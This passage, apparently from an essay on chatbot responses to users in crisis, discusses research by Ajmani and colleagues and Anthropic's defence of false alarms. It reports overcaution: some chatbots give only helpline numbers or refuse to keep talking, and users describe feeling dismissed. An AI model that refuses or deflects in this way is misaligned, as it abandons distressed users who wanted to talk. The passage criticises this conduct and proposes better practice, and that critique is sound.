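A false alarm can also hurt the person it was meant to help. Someone who finally confides in a chatbot and receives only a phone number may feel rejected even by a machine. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents became frustrated because the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and went to sleep instead of calling. Others said such referrals had made them feel dismissed.

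Anthropic defends its false alarms by saying that it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That defence is reasonable for a banner that people can dismiss while the conversation continues, but much weaker for a refusal to talk, because a person who is refused unnecessarily loses the conversation.

Ajmani and colleagues recommend that chatbots keep offering helplines but also prepare people to contact someone. A chatbot might ask users who in their life would be supportive, or help them practise what to say. With Carol, it could help draft a message to her sister for the morning. If it was a false alarm, she has spent two minutes on a message she needn't send. The recommendation rests on interviews and recollections, so a company that adopts it should check whether more users contact someone than when the chatbot shows only a helpline number.
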